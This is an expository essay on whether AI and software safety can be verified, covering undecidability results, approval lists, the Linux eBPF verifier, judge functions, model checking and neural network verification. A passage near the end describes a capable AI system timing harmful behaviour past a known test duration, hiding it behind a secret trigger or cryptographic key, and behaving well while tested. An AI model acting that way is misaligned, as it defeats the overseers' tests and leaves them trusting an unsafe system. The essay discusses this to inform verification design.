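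These machines do no useful work, but Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs*, show a similar result for useful programs. For any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and proves no false statements about it, and any program p, there is a program q that computes the same function and is longer and slower only by a modest factor, but T cannot prove that p and q are equivalent.

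On input x, the program q first spends a limited time, which grows with x, looking for a proof in T that q and p are equivalent. If it finds one, it returns p's answer plus 1. Otherwise it returns p's answer. If T did prove the equivalence, then from some input onwards q would find the proof and give different answers from p, so T would have proved a falsehood. Since T proves no falsehoods, no such proof exists, so the search always fails and q always agrees with p. This version works if p returns an answer for infinitely many inputs, and a slightly different one covers the remaining programs. As Case and Ralston stress, nothing in q is obscure. A reader who trusts T can see that q is correct, even though T cannot prove it.

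Useful software does not have to be like q, because engineers can delete the search and run p. Whether a theory can certify a program depends on how it is written as well as on what it does. Under the vault rule, at least, engineers can turn any program into one they can certify by adding a gate that blocks the command to open the vault before it takes effect. The new program never opens the vault, and the proof is short. If the original program was safe, the gate never blocks anything, so the new program behaves identically and can replace it.

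The replacement works only if the forbidden act has to pass through a point that the engineers control, where a machine can recognise it. A laboratory that must sometimes open the vault for legitimate research needs a mark on legitimate requests that the gate can check. The gate also cannot ensure that every customer gets an answer, because it can only block commands. Harm in general is even harder to prevent. Alfonseca and colleagues treat it as a single routine called HarmHumans, which engineers could simply remove if it existed, but a real disaster might consist of ordinary messages, purchases and experiments that are harmless one by one. Nobody has a precise description of every dangerous combination of such acts, and this would be a problem even if every property of programs were decidable.

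Engineers can also move to a stronger theory. The program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC has a one-line proof of safety in ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent". No single theory of the relevant kind proves every safe program safe, but each safe program has a proof in some theory, if only because anyone could add "this program is safe" as an axiom. Engineers therefore need grounds to believe the axiom they add. They have grounds to believe that ZFC is consistent, because anyone who accepts certificates written in ZFC already relies on its consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including the safety of unsafe programs. But engineers who added Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom would certify the Goldbach program by assuming what they wanted to know.

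### Whether a general AI must run arbitrary programs

If engineers can choose programs that have certificates, the pessimistic argument needs a reason why they cannot do so for advanced AI. The usual reason is that a general AI must be able to compute anything computable. Alfonseca and colleagues assume this, as do Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, and Gumbau Mezquita treats Turing-completeness and open-ended self-modification as what makes an AI general. Melo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, instead propose restricting AI to designs that always halt.

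The claim has to be that an AI will itself run whatever program comes along. It isn't enough that the AI's code is in a Turing-complete language, because so is nearly all software, including a two-line script that adds numbers. CSER replies with an example from the paper it criticises, Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. People could carry out any program by hand, but they choose what to work on for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle. An intelligent system would likewise choose routines that were likely to finish and to help with its task. CSER also doubts that a system that kept running arbitrary programs would deserve to be called "superintelligent".

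This reply describes normal operation well but is a weaker basis for a guarantee, which must also cover inputs from people trying to cause harm. Those people would choose exactly the programs that a sensible system would avoid. Building an AI that runs no arbitrary programs would also mean giving up more now than when CSER wrote in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs as part of their work.

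Even so, an AI that runs arbitrary programs can be certifiable. An emulator that simulates any Turing machine it receives, but has no connection to anything outside its own memory, can perform any computation and provably never opens the vault. The difficulty begins when the results guide actions, for example when an AI runs a program of unknown origin and orders chemicals according to the output. Engineers must then restrict the AI's actions, but they can still let it perform any computation.

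Engineers also have an advantage over a gatekeeper who must judge whatever arrives, because they can decide what goes into the machine. Fox quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says that "we would be toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine handed to us as a black box. But Fox adds that many of today's most advanced models are black boxes. Their developers choose the structure and the training process, and training sets the numbers that determine what the model does. Such a model is a particular program, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a certificate for it, but nobody designed it to have one. CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

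## Designs that can be checked

The engineers at the laboratory need one program that keeps the vault shut and does useful work, not a verdict on every possible program. They can therefore run a program only if someone has shown that it meets the specification. A gatekeeper with this policy refuses every other program, even if it is safe. It can be sound and always reach a verdict, but it cannot be complete. How much this matters depends on which safe programs it refuses and whether anyone needs them.

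### What an approval list must contain

Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition for such a gatekeeper to succeed. Let P be the set of all safe programs, and let O be the obligatory ones, which the gatekeeper must let through because the laboratory cannot work without them. The list A of approved programs must satisfy

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

So the list contains every obligatory program and no unsafe one. It may include or omit other safe programs. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some decidable list does. If the gatekeeper may leave a program waiting forever, the list need only be confirmable.

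Suppose the laboratory needs only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. Anyone can recognise such a program by reading it, and none of them opens the vault, so the list of all of them meets the condition. If the laboratory instead required that every safe program be allowed to run, A would have to equal P, and no list would work because safety is not confirmable. Real needs fall between these two cases.

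A computer may be able to list all the required programs without being able to check whether a given program is one of them. For example, it can list every program that stops on a blank input by running all programs in alternation and writing down each one that finishes. But if a program has not yet appeared on the list, this method gives no way to tell whether it ever will.

### The safe program that every verifier misses

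The program that searches for a certificate of its own safety, and opens the vault if it finds one, is safe but missing from every sound list. To build it, take a verifier V that reads a program and a candidate certificate and always answers yes or no. The new program, q, has three parts:

1. a stored text v, which is the complete code of V;
2. a stored text w, which is a copy of part 3;
3. instructions that join v, w and a second copy of w, with the punctuation that marks stored texts, into one text t. They then run V on t with every possible certificate in turn, and open the vault if V ever answers yes.

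t is exactly the text of q, because q consists of v, then w, then the instructions that w copies. So q can examine itself without containing a complete copy of itself, which would be impossible.

A sound V never accepts a certificate for q, because q would then open the vault. V's code appears only once in q, and the rest of q has the same length whatever V is, so a sound verifier of n bits fails to certify a safe program of n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the rest of q added 938 to 949 characters. None of the verifiers certified the program built against it, and none of the four programs opened the vault within 100,000 steps.

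The verifier fails to approve q, but nobody needs q, because it does nothing an observer can see. A program with no instructions to act behaves the same way, and the verifier can approve it. For every other safe program, adding the gate that blocks the vault command produces a program that behaves the same way as the original and that the verifier can approve.

Rules that require a program to always return an answer are different. Suppose a computer can generate a list of programs p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, each of which returns a number for every input. Consider the function that takes n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1. This function is computable and always has an answer, but no program on the list computes it, because it differs from pₙ on input n. So every checkable list of programs that always answer leaves out some computable function, and a program for that function cannot be rewritten into one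 on the list.

### Languages in which every program stops

The best-known lists of this kind are programming languages that exclude endless computation. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposes one for functional programming, a style in which a program is a set of equations that define functions. The programmer writes ordinary source code, and the compiler checks that whenever a function calls itself, the call works on a smaller piece of finite data. For example, a function that sums a list can add the first number to the sum of the rest, because the rest is shorter and so the calls must end.

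A laboratory controller must run for years, so a language that allowed only finite tasks would be of little use. Turner therefore distinguishes finite data from *codata*, which may be endless, such as a stream of commands. Telford and Turner explain in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP* that the compiler must require every function that produces an endless stream to be productive, which means that each next item arrives after finitely many steps. The controller can then run forever without getting stuck.

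Some programs always stop, but the compiler rejects them because its check cannot show this. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one number from a list, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. It always stops because each group is shorter than the original list. But the groups are new lists, not parts of the original, so a compiler that checks only for direct parts rejects the program. The programmer can fix this by adding a counter that starts at the length of the list and falls by one with each call.

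No such fix exists for the language's own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and carries it out. Suppose the language had an interpreter I, so that I(p, x) is the result of running program p on input x. A programmer could then write

d(p) = I(p, p) + 1.

Since d is a program in the language, it stops on every input, including its own text. But I(d, d) is by definition d(d), so d(d) = d(d) + 1, which no number satisfies. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because d runs forever on its own text.

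The argument requires d to use its input twice, once as a program and once as that program's input. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) states the theorem with this condition, for machine languages that have an instruction for duplicating the input. The condition matters because a language's type rules, which say what kind of data each operation accepts, can make d impossible to write. *Pairwise Independence of Representation, Classification, and Composition in Finite Extensional Magmas* (Palmieri, 2026) cites a 2016 paper in which Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg use this fact to write an interpreter for F-omega, a language in which every program stops, in F-omega itself. Their interpreter takes programs in a specially typed form, whereas the impossible interpreter would accept arbitrary text.

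A programmer can also write an interpreter that takes a step limit as a third input and reports "not finished" when it reaches the limit, so it always stops. The language cannot express a function that computes a sufficient limit for every program and input, because combining that function with this interpreter would give I.

### Over-approximating behaviour

*Abstract interpretation* checks programs written in ordinary languages, usually without help from the programmer. For each variable, it works out a description, such as a range, that covers every value the variable could have. It does this along every branch of the program, and if no description includes a breach, no run of the program can contain one. The descriptions may also cover values that never occur, so the method over-approximates what the program does.

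Suppose a program starts a counter at 0, adds 2 at every step and opens the vault at 7. A simple analysis of this kind, which tracks the counter's range, rejects the program. The range starts at 0, then grows to 0 to 2, 0 to 4, and so on. To finish, the analysis settles on "0 or more", which includes 7. An analysis that tracks whether the counter is odd or even approves the program immediately.

Losing track of how two values are related has a similar effect. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 10, copies it to y, and opens the vault if y − x equals 3. The difference is always 0. But an analysis that keeps separate ranges for x and y shows only that the difference lies between −10 and 10, so it rejects the program.

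Each kind of description that engineers add lets the analysis approve more safe programs but makes it slower. They can't make it approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one this way. If an algorithm gave every program a description, never gave a safe and an unsafe program the same one, and could tell which descriptions were safe, it would decide the vault rule, which no algorithm can do.

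### Who supplies the invariant

A *prover* takes a program, a specification and an invariant for each loop. It checks the invariants, but finding ones that work can be much harder than understanding the specification.

The claim to prove about the counter program is that the counter never equals 7. This is true at every step, but it fails as an invariant because it allows the counter to be 5, and the next step would then make it 7. Each step preserves "the counter is at least 0", but that claim does not exclude 7. Each step also preserves "the counter is even", which does exclude 7. The prover thus needs a stronger claim than the one it has to prove, and evenness appears in neither the program nor the specification. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe program, because safety would then be confirmable, and it is not.

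Bugrara (2019) concludes in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* that no prover can be fully automatic for every program, so people have to help it, and non-experts find loop invariants difficult to write. People also take shortcuts, as Bugrara did when proving facts about small Ethereum programs. Bugrara found no quick way to work out the longest message the proof could cover, and limited messages to 2^16 bytes. The proof is valid only for messages up to that length.

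AI can take over part of this work. *Quokka* (2025) uses language models to propose loop invariants. It stresses that correct invariants are easy to produce, because any condition that always holds qualifies, but that useful ones must be strong enough to help prove the claim. The model does not need to be trustworthy, because a false invariant only wastes time when the prover's checks fail.

*Proof-carrying code* applies the same division of labour to whole programs. The producer sends a program with a proof that it meets the recipient's specification. The recipient checks the proof and runs the program only if every step follows an accepted rule and the conclusion is about this program. The recipient therefore refuses even a safe program if the producer has not found a proof, either because it is hard to find or because none exists in the agreed theory. According to Bugrara, academics had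 studied the technique extensively by 2019, but nobody had put it into practice.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

One of the most heavily used approval lists is in Linux. A system called eBPF lets developers load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A bug there can crash the whole computer, so a verifier examines every program before it runs. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab (2024) calls this verifier the world's most widely used abstract interpreter.

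The verifier receives bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from C or Rust code. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, the program must always stop, must not read arbitrary or uninitialised memory, and must not deadlock, among many other rules. The verifier follows every path and tracks the range and type of each value. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier checks one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. It stops after inspecting a million instructions, counting an instruction again on every path and every pass through a loop. Before kernel version 5.3, it rejected every program containing a loop.

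In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 cases in which the verifier refused a program, taken from online questions, bug reports, code changes and the kernel's tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. In the other 44 the developer's code was correct, and the fix was needed in the compiler (18 cases), the system's configuration (14) or the verifier (12). The sample includes only refusals that somebody recorded, so it does not show how often the verifier refuses safe programs overall.

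When a verifier refuses safe programs, it can change how developers design software. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 code changes in popular eBPF projects and confirmed that the verifier had refused a safe program in each case. The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one system for speeding up a data cache had to divide it into seven programs when two would have been enough. In 22 other cases, developers rewrote source code so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier could analyze.

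Better analysis lets a verifier accept some of these programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects because it explores a branch that can never run. The verifier keeps two descriptions of each number, one of its range and one of its individual bits. If no number fits both, the branch is unreachable, and a version of the verifier that checks for this accepts all five programs. On 5,563 other test cases, it gave the same verdicts as the standard verifier.

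Sun (2025) proposed a form of proof-carrying code for the same verifier in *bpf*, a set of changes posted to the Linux developers' mailing list. When the verifier cannot prove a mathematical condition itself, it sends the exact condition to a program outside the kernel, which searches for a proof and returns it for the kernel to check. The search tools have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel needs to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, and checking the largest proofs, up to 8.4 megabytes long, took about three seconds.

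Jia and colleagues prefer to remove the verifier. In their system, Rex, developers write extensions in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. A small program monitors each extension while it runs, and a timer stops any that runs too long. Rex therefore avoids refusing complex programs in advance, but users must trust the Rust compiler, and Rex may stop an extension before it finishes.

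An approved eBPF program is safe only by eBPF's own rules. Jia and colleagues explain that those rules protect the kernel from programming mistakes, and that a trusted administrator is expected to load the programs. A program that discards every message the computer receives can still be approved.

### Checking each action or output

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to enforce a security rule. Checking programs before they run, and refusing those that fail, can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A monitor instead watches the program as it runs and steps in just before a violation, and a rewriter changes the program beforehand so that it cannot violate the rule. The vault gate works in this way. A monitor must be able to detect each forbidden act at least one step ahead.

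*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), a paper from the company Mashin, describes a programming language based on this idea. Programs can perform any computation, but the language has no command that acts on the outside world. Instead, a program produces an *intent*, a finite record of a proposed action, such as refunding a certain amount to a certain customer. A separate system compares each intent with a written policy, records its decision, and then carries out the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. Checking whether one proposed refund exceeds a limit takes a single comparison, although whether a program will ever exceed its limit is undecidable.

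McCann proved in the proof checker Rocq that no action in this model can bypass the policy. The proof does not show that the policy is wise. The policy can block a refund that is too large, but it will approve a refund within the limit to a customer who lied about a purchase, unless its author found a way to detect the lie from the recorded data.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply a similar check to AI outputs. They propose building systems from a finite set of parts and operations with proven properties, so that every finite combination inherits those properties. Ordinary neural networks fit the scheme in one respect, because they always stop after a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations.

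Their next step is a *judge function* J(i, o), which returns true if output o is acceptable for input i, and false otherwise. The complete system works as follows:

1. Run the model on input i to obtain output o.
2. Compute J(i, o).
3. If the result is true, return o. If it is false, return a substitute output that the judge accepts for i.

Every output now satisfies the judge, whatever the model does internally, so nobody has to understand the model. The guarantee requires that the model and the judge always stop and that an acceptable substitute output exists for every input.

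A system doesn't always inherit the properties of its parts. If every part in a chain always stops, the chain does too. But if a module may change a patient's dose by at most 1 milligram, two such modules in sequence can change it by 2 milligrams, although each one obeys its limit. The same thing happens if one module runs repeatedly.

Melo and colleagues say that loops can break their guarantee. A language model could generate text forever if its operators did not cap the length, and an AI agent adds an outer loop in which the model plans, acts and looks at the result. If the agent never reaches a final output, the judge has nothing to evaluate. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They add that stopping makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. This decidability also depends on their assumption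 that inputs have a fixed length. If inputs can be of any length, Rice's result for programs that always stop applies, and rules about all inputs can remain undecidable.

Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. In one of their examples, a model is given a photograph and returns a number for its confidence that the picture shows a cat. Forcing the number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, but not a correct answer. A judge that could guarantee the right answer would have to recognise cats perfectly. The vault's judge is easy to write because it only has to look for one command, but a judge for harmless medical advice would need a definition of harmless advice that nobody has. Melo and colleagues also note that the formal guarantee is lost when developers train a second model to act as the judge, as some now do.

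Finding a safe substitute output can also be hard. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a ventilator has no equally harmless way to do nothing, so its judge would need an acceptable action for every situation.

### What the refused programs might be worth

Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines crude lists exclude, using small machines whose behaviour he could classify exactly. One list included only machines in which the forbidden operation appeared nowhere. It therefore included no unsafe machines, but it excluded safe ones in which the operation appeared only in a part that no run would reach. It included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, the corresponding list included only machines that published nothing, and its share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

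More careful methods lost much less. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language, using methods that gave a verdict only when they had finite evidence for it. They certified 98.2% of the programs for safety and were never wrong. For secrecy, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification he could establish. The two sets of figures do not measure the same thing, because these methods look at more than whether a forbidden instruction appears and the programs were very short. Neither set shows what share of useful programs a list would refuse, because Pérez-Acle weighted every possible program equally, and engineers do not write programs at random.

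The more important question is whether the refused programs include capabilities that no approved program can match. Under the vault rule they do not, provided that the gate can detect every way of opening the vault. Rules that demand an answer do exclude some capabilities, but only a narrow set. Sorting, simulation, planning and image recognition all have versions that stop, and a language in which every program stops can express them if the programmer can state a limit on the work involved. Even a compiler for the language can be written in the language itself, since translation always finishes. The language cannot express an agent that writes arbitrary programs in that same language and runs each one to completion, however long that takes. It can express an agent that stops each run after a fixed number of steps, and for everyday work the difference may never show. The difference could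 matter for open-ended mathematical search, where nobody knows in advance how long a successful run will take.

Under a design like McCann's, the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues had in mind for problems such as epidemics and climate change could still perform any computation. A harder obstacle is that such a machine is valuable for judgements that nobody can specify. A doctor can often recognise a good treatment plan without being able to write down a rule that separates good plans from bad ones. A trained model may learn to do the same, but a verifier has no rule to check its plans against. Engineers can certify that the model stops, that its outputs have the right form and that it never sends a forbidden command. A certificate based on those properties does not cover the model's advice, but if the engineers refuse every system whose advice they cannot certify as good, they lose the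 model's main use.

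## Finite machines and time limits

An approval list refuses some safe programs because no algorithm can judge every program correctly. The proof assumes that programs have unlimited memory, but every real computer has a fixed amount. On such a machine, an algorithm can decide the vault rule for every program, so the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Why bounded memory makes every question decidable

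A machine's *configuration* is its complete state at one moment, including the contents of its memory and its place in its program. If the machine receives no outside input, each configuration determines the next. So if a configuration occurs twice, the machine will repeat the steps in between forever. A machine with m bits of state has 2^m possible configurations, so after 2^m steps it has either stopped or entered a loop. If the vault hasn't opened by then, it never will.

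The same reasoning covers a machine that receives messages. Each configuration then has one possible successor for each message, and the engineers must find out whether any chain of messages leads from the start to a breach. The shortest such chain never visits a configuration twice, because leaving out the steps between the two visits would make it shorter, so the search only needs to cover chains of fewer than 2^m steps.

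If the program that adds 2 to a counter at every step and opens the vault at 7 has an eight-bit counter, the counter can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, and adding 2 to 254 wraps it around to 0. After 128 steps, the program is back in its first configuration without having reached 7, so watching those steps proves that it is safe.

The finite version needs its own check. If the program adds 3 instead, the counter in ordinary arithmetic goes 3, 6, 9 and so on, and never equals 7. In eight bits it wraps around and reaches 7 at step 173, because 173 × 3 = 519 = 2 × 256 + 7. A proof that assumed ordinary whole numbers would have certified a program that opens the vault.

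The Goldbach program also changes if it stores the number it is testing in 64 bits, because it then cannot go beyond about 1.8 × 10^19. Mathematicians have already checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. Extending that check to about 4.6 times its present range would show whether this version is safe, even if the conjecture remained open.

For most programs, though, checking every configuration would take far too long. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so a program with a kilobyte of memory can have 2^8192 configurations, or about 10^2466. A computer that had checked a billion billion configurations every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35 of them, enough for a program with 118 bits of memory, or just under 15 bytes.

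### Searching without listing configurations

Engineers do check programs with far more memory than that, because they do not examine configurations one at a time. *Bounded model checking* turns the question of whether a program can break a rule within k steps into a single logical formula. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₖ stand for the successive configurations. The formula is

Start(s₀) and Step(s₀, s₁) and … and Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (Breach(s₀) or … or Breach(sₖ)).

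Start(s) means that the program can begin in configuration s, Step(s, t) that it can move from s to t in one step, and Breach(s) that it opens the vault in s. The unknowns are the bits of the configurations. A program called a *SAT solver* then searches for yes-or-no values of these bits that make the formula true. Any solution is a complete record of a breach, which the engineers can replay. If there is no solution, no starting point and no sequence of messages leads to a breach within k steps.

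The method saves work because a solver can rule out huge numbers of cases together. Suppose a program reads two 32-bit numbers, x and y, and opens the vault if x is even and x + 2y is odd. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs. But the last bit of x + 2y is always the same as the last bit of x, so a solver can show that the vault never opens by looking only at last bits. Automatic tools for C and Java programs, many of which use this method, compete every year in the Competition on Software Verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth round.

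Bounded model checking can miss a breach because its formula covers only k steps, and the breach might come at step k + 1. For the eight-bit counter, 128 steps cover everything the program will ever do. A 64-bit counter that goes up in twos repeats only after 2^63 steps, so the formula would need 2^63 copies of Step. The invariant that the counter is even proves the same fact in one line for a counter of any size, so engineers often combine bounded model checking with invariants.

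The method can also fail on a short program if the formula is hard to solve. Suppose a program multiplies two numbers it receives, both greater than 1, and opens the vault if the product equals a particular 600-digit number. To find a breach, the solver has to factor that number. Multiplication mixes the bits of its inputs so thoroughly that the solver can rule out few cases at once. It may run for longer than anyone can wait, even though the person who wrote the program may already know the factors.

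### What a time limit buys

Engineers can also limit how long a program runs. Ethereum, a blockchain that executes programs for its users, limits the computation in each transaction and stops any transaction that would exceed the limit. With a limit of T steps, the vault rule becomes "does not open the vault within T steps", and anyone can settle it by running the program for T steps on an isolated machine. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can reach the verdict sooner for every program by reading the code instead.

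Suppose that a checker D takes any program and any limit T, and always answers correctly whether the program keeps the vault shut for T steps. Pérez-Acle writes a program d that contains D and the number T, and that can reconstruct its own text in the same way as the program that searches for a certificate of its own safety. It has two instructions:

1. Run D on the text of d, with the limit T.
2. If D answers "safe", open the vault. If D answers "unsafe", stop.

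If d completes both instructions within T steps, D is wrong whichever answer it gives. D can be right only if it answers too late for d to act within the limit. The vault then stays shut for all T steps, so "safe" is the correct answer.

The time that D needs follows from this. Let t be the number of steps that D takes on this program, and ℓ the length of the input that D reads. Suppose that running D inside another program takes at most c times as long as running it directly, and that d needs c₀ further steps to act on the answer. Then D can be right only if

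c(t + ℓ) + c₀ ≥ T,

so t must be at least roughly T/c. If c is 10 and the limit is a billion steps, D needs about 100 million steps for this one program. The program stays short, because doubling T adds only one bit to its text.

Pérez-Acle ran this construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated each program for the whole limit T was right every time and took T + 1 steps. Each of the other seven was wrong at every limit about the program written against it. One simulated only the first half of the limit and answered after T/2 + 1 steps, and the program written against it opened the vault two steps later. Another searched the code for the forbidden command, and a third based its answers on program length.

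In the worst case, a pre-check that is always right is therefore not much faster than running the program in isolation for its full time. Tools that are much faster on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer, as the Linux verifier does when it refuses a safe program. For a short task with no input, the engineers lose little, since they can run the program first. A controller that reacts to messages is harder to test this way, because its behavior depends on the sequence of messages and nobody can try every sequence.

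Some programs, such as the counter, have short certificates, which save the checker time because somebody else has already found the evidence. But if every program had short, quickly checkable evidence for the correct verdict, safe or unsafe, then so would every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Pérez-Acle notes that whether they all do is an open question in complexity theory.

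### How much memory a checker needs

A similar argument applies to memory. Suppose a checker is always right about every program that fits into m bits of memory, with no limit on steps. A program can run this checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. This program needs the memory that the checker uses, plus a fixed amount for the checker's code and a few instructions. If the total were m bits or less, the checker would have to be right about this program, but it would be wrong. The checker must therefore use more than m bits minus that fixed amount. Broadly, no computer can always be right about all the programs that would fit into a computer of its own size.

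If time doesn't matter, a checker can work with about twice the memory of the program it checks. For a program with m bits of memory, it uses m bits to simulate that memory and another m bits to count steps up to 2^m.

Pérez-Acle also derives a time of the order of 2^m steps, but for programs whose *text* is about m bits long. The program that takes this long to check may use far more than m bits of memory, so the argument does not show that checking programs confined to m bits of memory needs that much time. Still, nobody knows a method that checks all such programs quickly, and none exists if, as most complexity theorists believe, some problems that need only modest memory cannot be solved in modest time.

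These limits apply to a checker that must reach a correct verdict on every program of a given size. A certificate checker can be much smaller than the programs it approves, because another machine searches for the certificates. The proposed addition to the Linux verifier divides the work this way. So a civilization can certify its largest computer systems without a still larger computer, provided that somebody can find certificates for them.

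### Random programs and deliberate ones

The programs in these proofs are designed to defeat a checker. To find out how often ordinary programs cause the same trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran tests of different durations and compared the results with the programs' true classification, excluding programs he could not classify.

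Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and half of those opened the vault within the first 2 to 6 steps, depending on their length. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The sample contained roughly 35,000 unsafe programs, so a test of 128 steps very probably misses fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe programs generated in this way.

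Longer tests did not remove every error for secrecy. From 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. When Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly rejected programs at 1,024 and 4,096 steps, every one published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

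Random programs are a poor guide to software written for a purpose. Pérez-Acle describes a program that counts down from a number d and opens the vault at step 2d + 3. Any test of fixed length will miss the opening if d is large enough, and a larger d takes only a few more digits to write. Such delays also arise by accident. A counter that records hundredths of a second up to 2^31 − 1 overflows after about 248 days. If the overflow makes a controller fail, a six-month test will not reveal the fault.

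A capable system that writes software and knows how long the test lasts can choose d accordingly. Keeping the duration secret helps only against short delays. Even if the engineers tested a program for as long as they will ever let it run, they would still have to test the inputs it will receive. A program might open the vault only when it receives one particular 128-bit message. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit messages, so nobody will find the right one by trying them. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes a stronger version, in which the harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, and verifying that the system is safe is as hard as breaking the cryptography.

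Yao argues that for highly capable AI the worst case is what matters. A powerful optimizer with the wrong objective would search for dangerous edge cases rather than meet them by chance, and it might behave well during testing. The argument depends on the system having such an objective. If it has none, figures like those for random programs are less misleading, though still not directly applicable. But engineers cannot determine from tests which kind of system they have if a harmful one would pass the same tests.

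Yao also claims that verification stays hard when some error is acceptable. The theorem behind this claim covers only tolerances smaller than the smallest possible non-zero error rate, so a single bad input counts as failure. For larger tolerances, random testing is useful. If a program fails on one input in a million, three million random inputs have about a 95% chance of revealing a failure. This works when inputs in real use resemble the test inputs, and it doesn't protect against an opponent who deliberately picks a bad input.

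Tests therefore lose most of their value when the author of the program wants to defeat them. A sound verifier keeps its value because a hostile author cannot write an unsafe program that it will accept. At worst, it rejects some software that the engineers could have used, but it does not expose them to a breach.

### Neural networks

A trained neural network is in some ways a simple program. The most common type passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *parameters*, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network has no loops, so it always stops after the same number of operations.

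Many questions about a ReLU network are decidable, even if its inputs may be any real numbers in a given range. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0. For all inputs that produce the same pattern of active and zero ReLUs, the network is a single linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any of those inputs makes it break a simple specification. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, so an algorithm can check them one by one.

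No known method avoids this exponential growth in every case, and a benchmark by Edoardo Manino shows why. The benchmark, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, turns logical puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that all the conditions hold. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such puzzle quickly.

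The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each variable. If every variable is exactly 0 or 1, then ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 when the condition above holds and 1 when it fails. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so the network can also detect values in between. Suppose the vault opens exactly when all these expressions equal 0. Proving that no input opens the vault is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

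Yao proves that, in general, deciding whether a system is safe on all its inputs is *coNP-complete*. A single counterexample proves a system unsafe and can be checked quickly, but nobody knows of a kind of proof of safety that can always be checked as quickly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm decides every case quickly.

Practical verifiers begin much as abstract interpretation does, by working out a range for each number the network computes. If the ranges are too wide to rule out a breach, the verifier picks a ReLU, treats its two cases separately, and works out narrower ranges for each. Each further split can double the work. How much this method can verify depends on the network, and the annual competition gives the best available measure.

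In July 2026 the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. It proved that the specification held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. One set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, single problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three programs each settled all 186 problems in the set, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, Vibecheck, took second place overall. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

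The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The difficulty of a problem depends partly on the network's size, but it also increases with the range of inputs. Some of the 18 problems about VGG-16 allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One set contains 60,000 problems about six image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to make proofs possible. With 1,000 seconds for each problem, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of them. The competition took 60 problems from this set, deliberately including many hard ones, and the winner settled 38.

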